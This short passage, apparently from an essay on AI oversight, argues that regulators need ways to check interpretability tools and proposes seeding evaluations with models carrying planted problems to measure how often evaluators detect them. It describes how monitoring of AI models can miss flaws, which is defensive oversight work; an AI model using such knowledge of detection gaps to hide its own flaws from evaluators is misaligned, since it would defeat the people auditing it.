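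An outside regulator would not automatically correct errors in interpretability research. The FDA can approve a drug that works even if scientists misunderstand why it works, and an AI regulator could make a sound decision about a model without discovering that an interpretability tool had mislabelled the model's features. Outside evaluators who use such a tool rely on its results and have no model of their own to sell, but they still need some way to find out what they have missed.

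A regulator could test interpretability tools by mixing models with planted problems among the ordinary models it sends to evaluators. If an evaluator found the problem in 16 of 20 planted cases, its true detection rate on such cases would probably lie between 58% and 92%. The regulator could publish the results for each tool without revealing a company's secrets, so researchers elsewhere would know which tools had failed.
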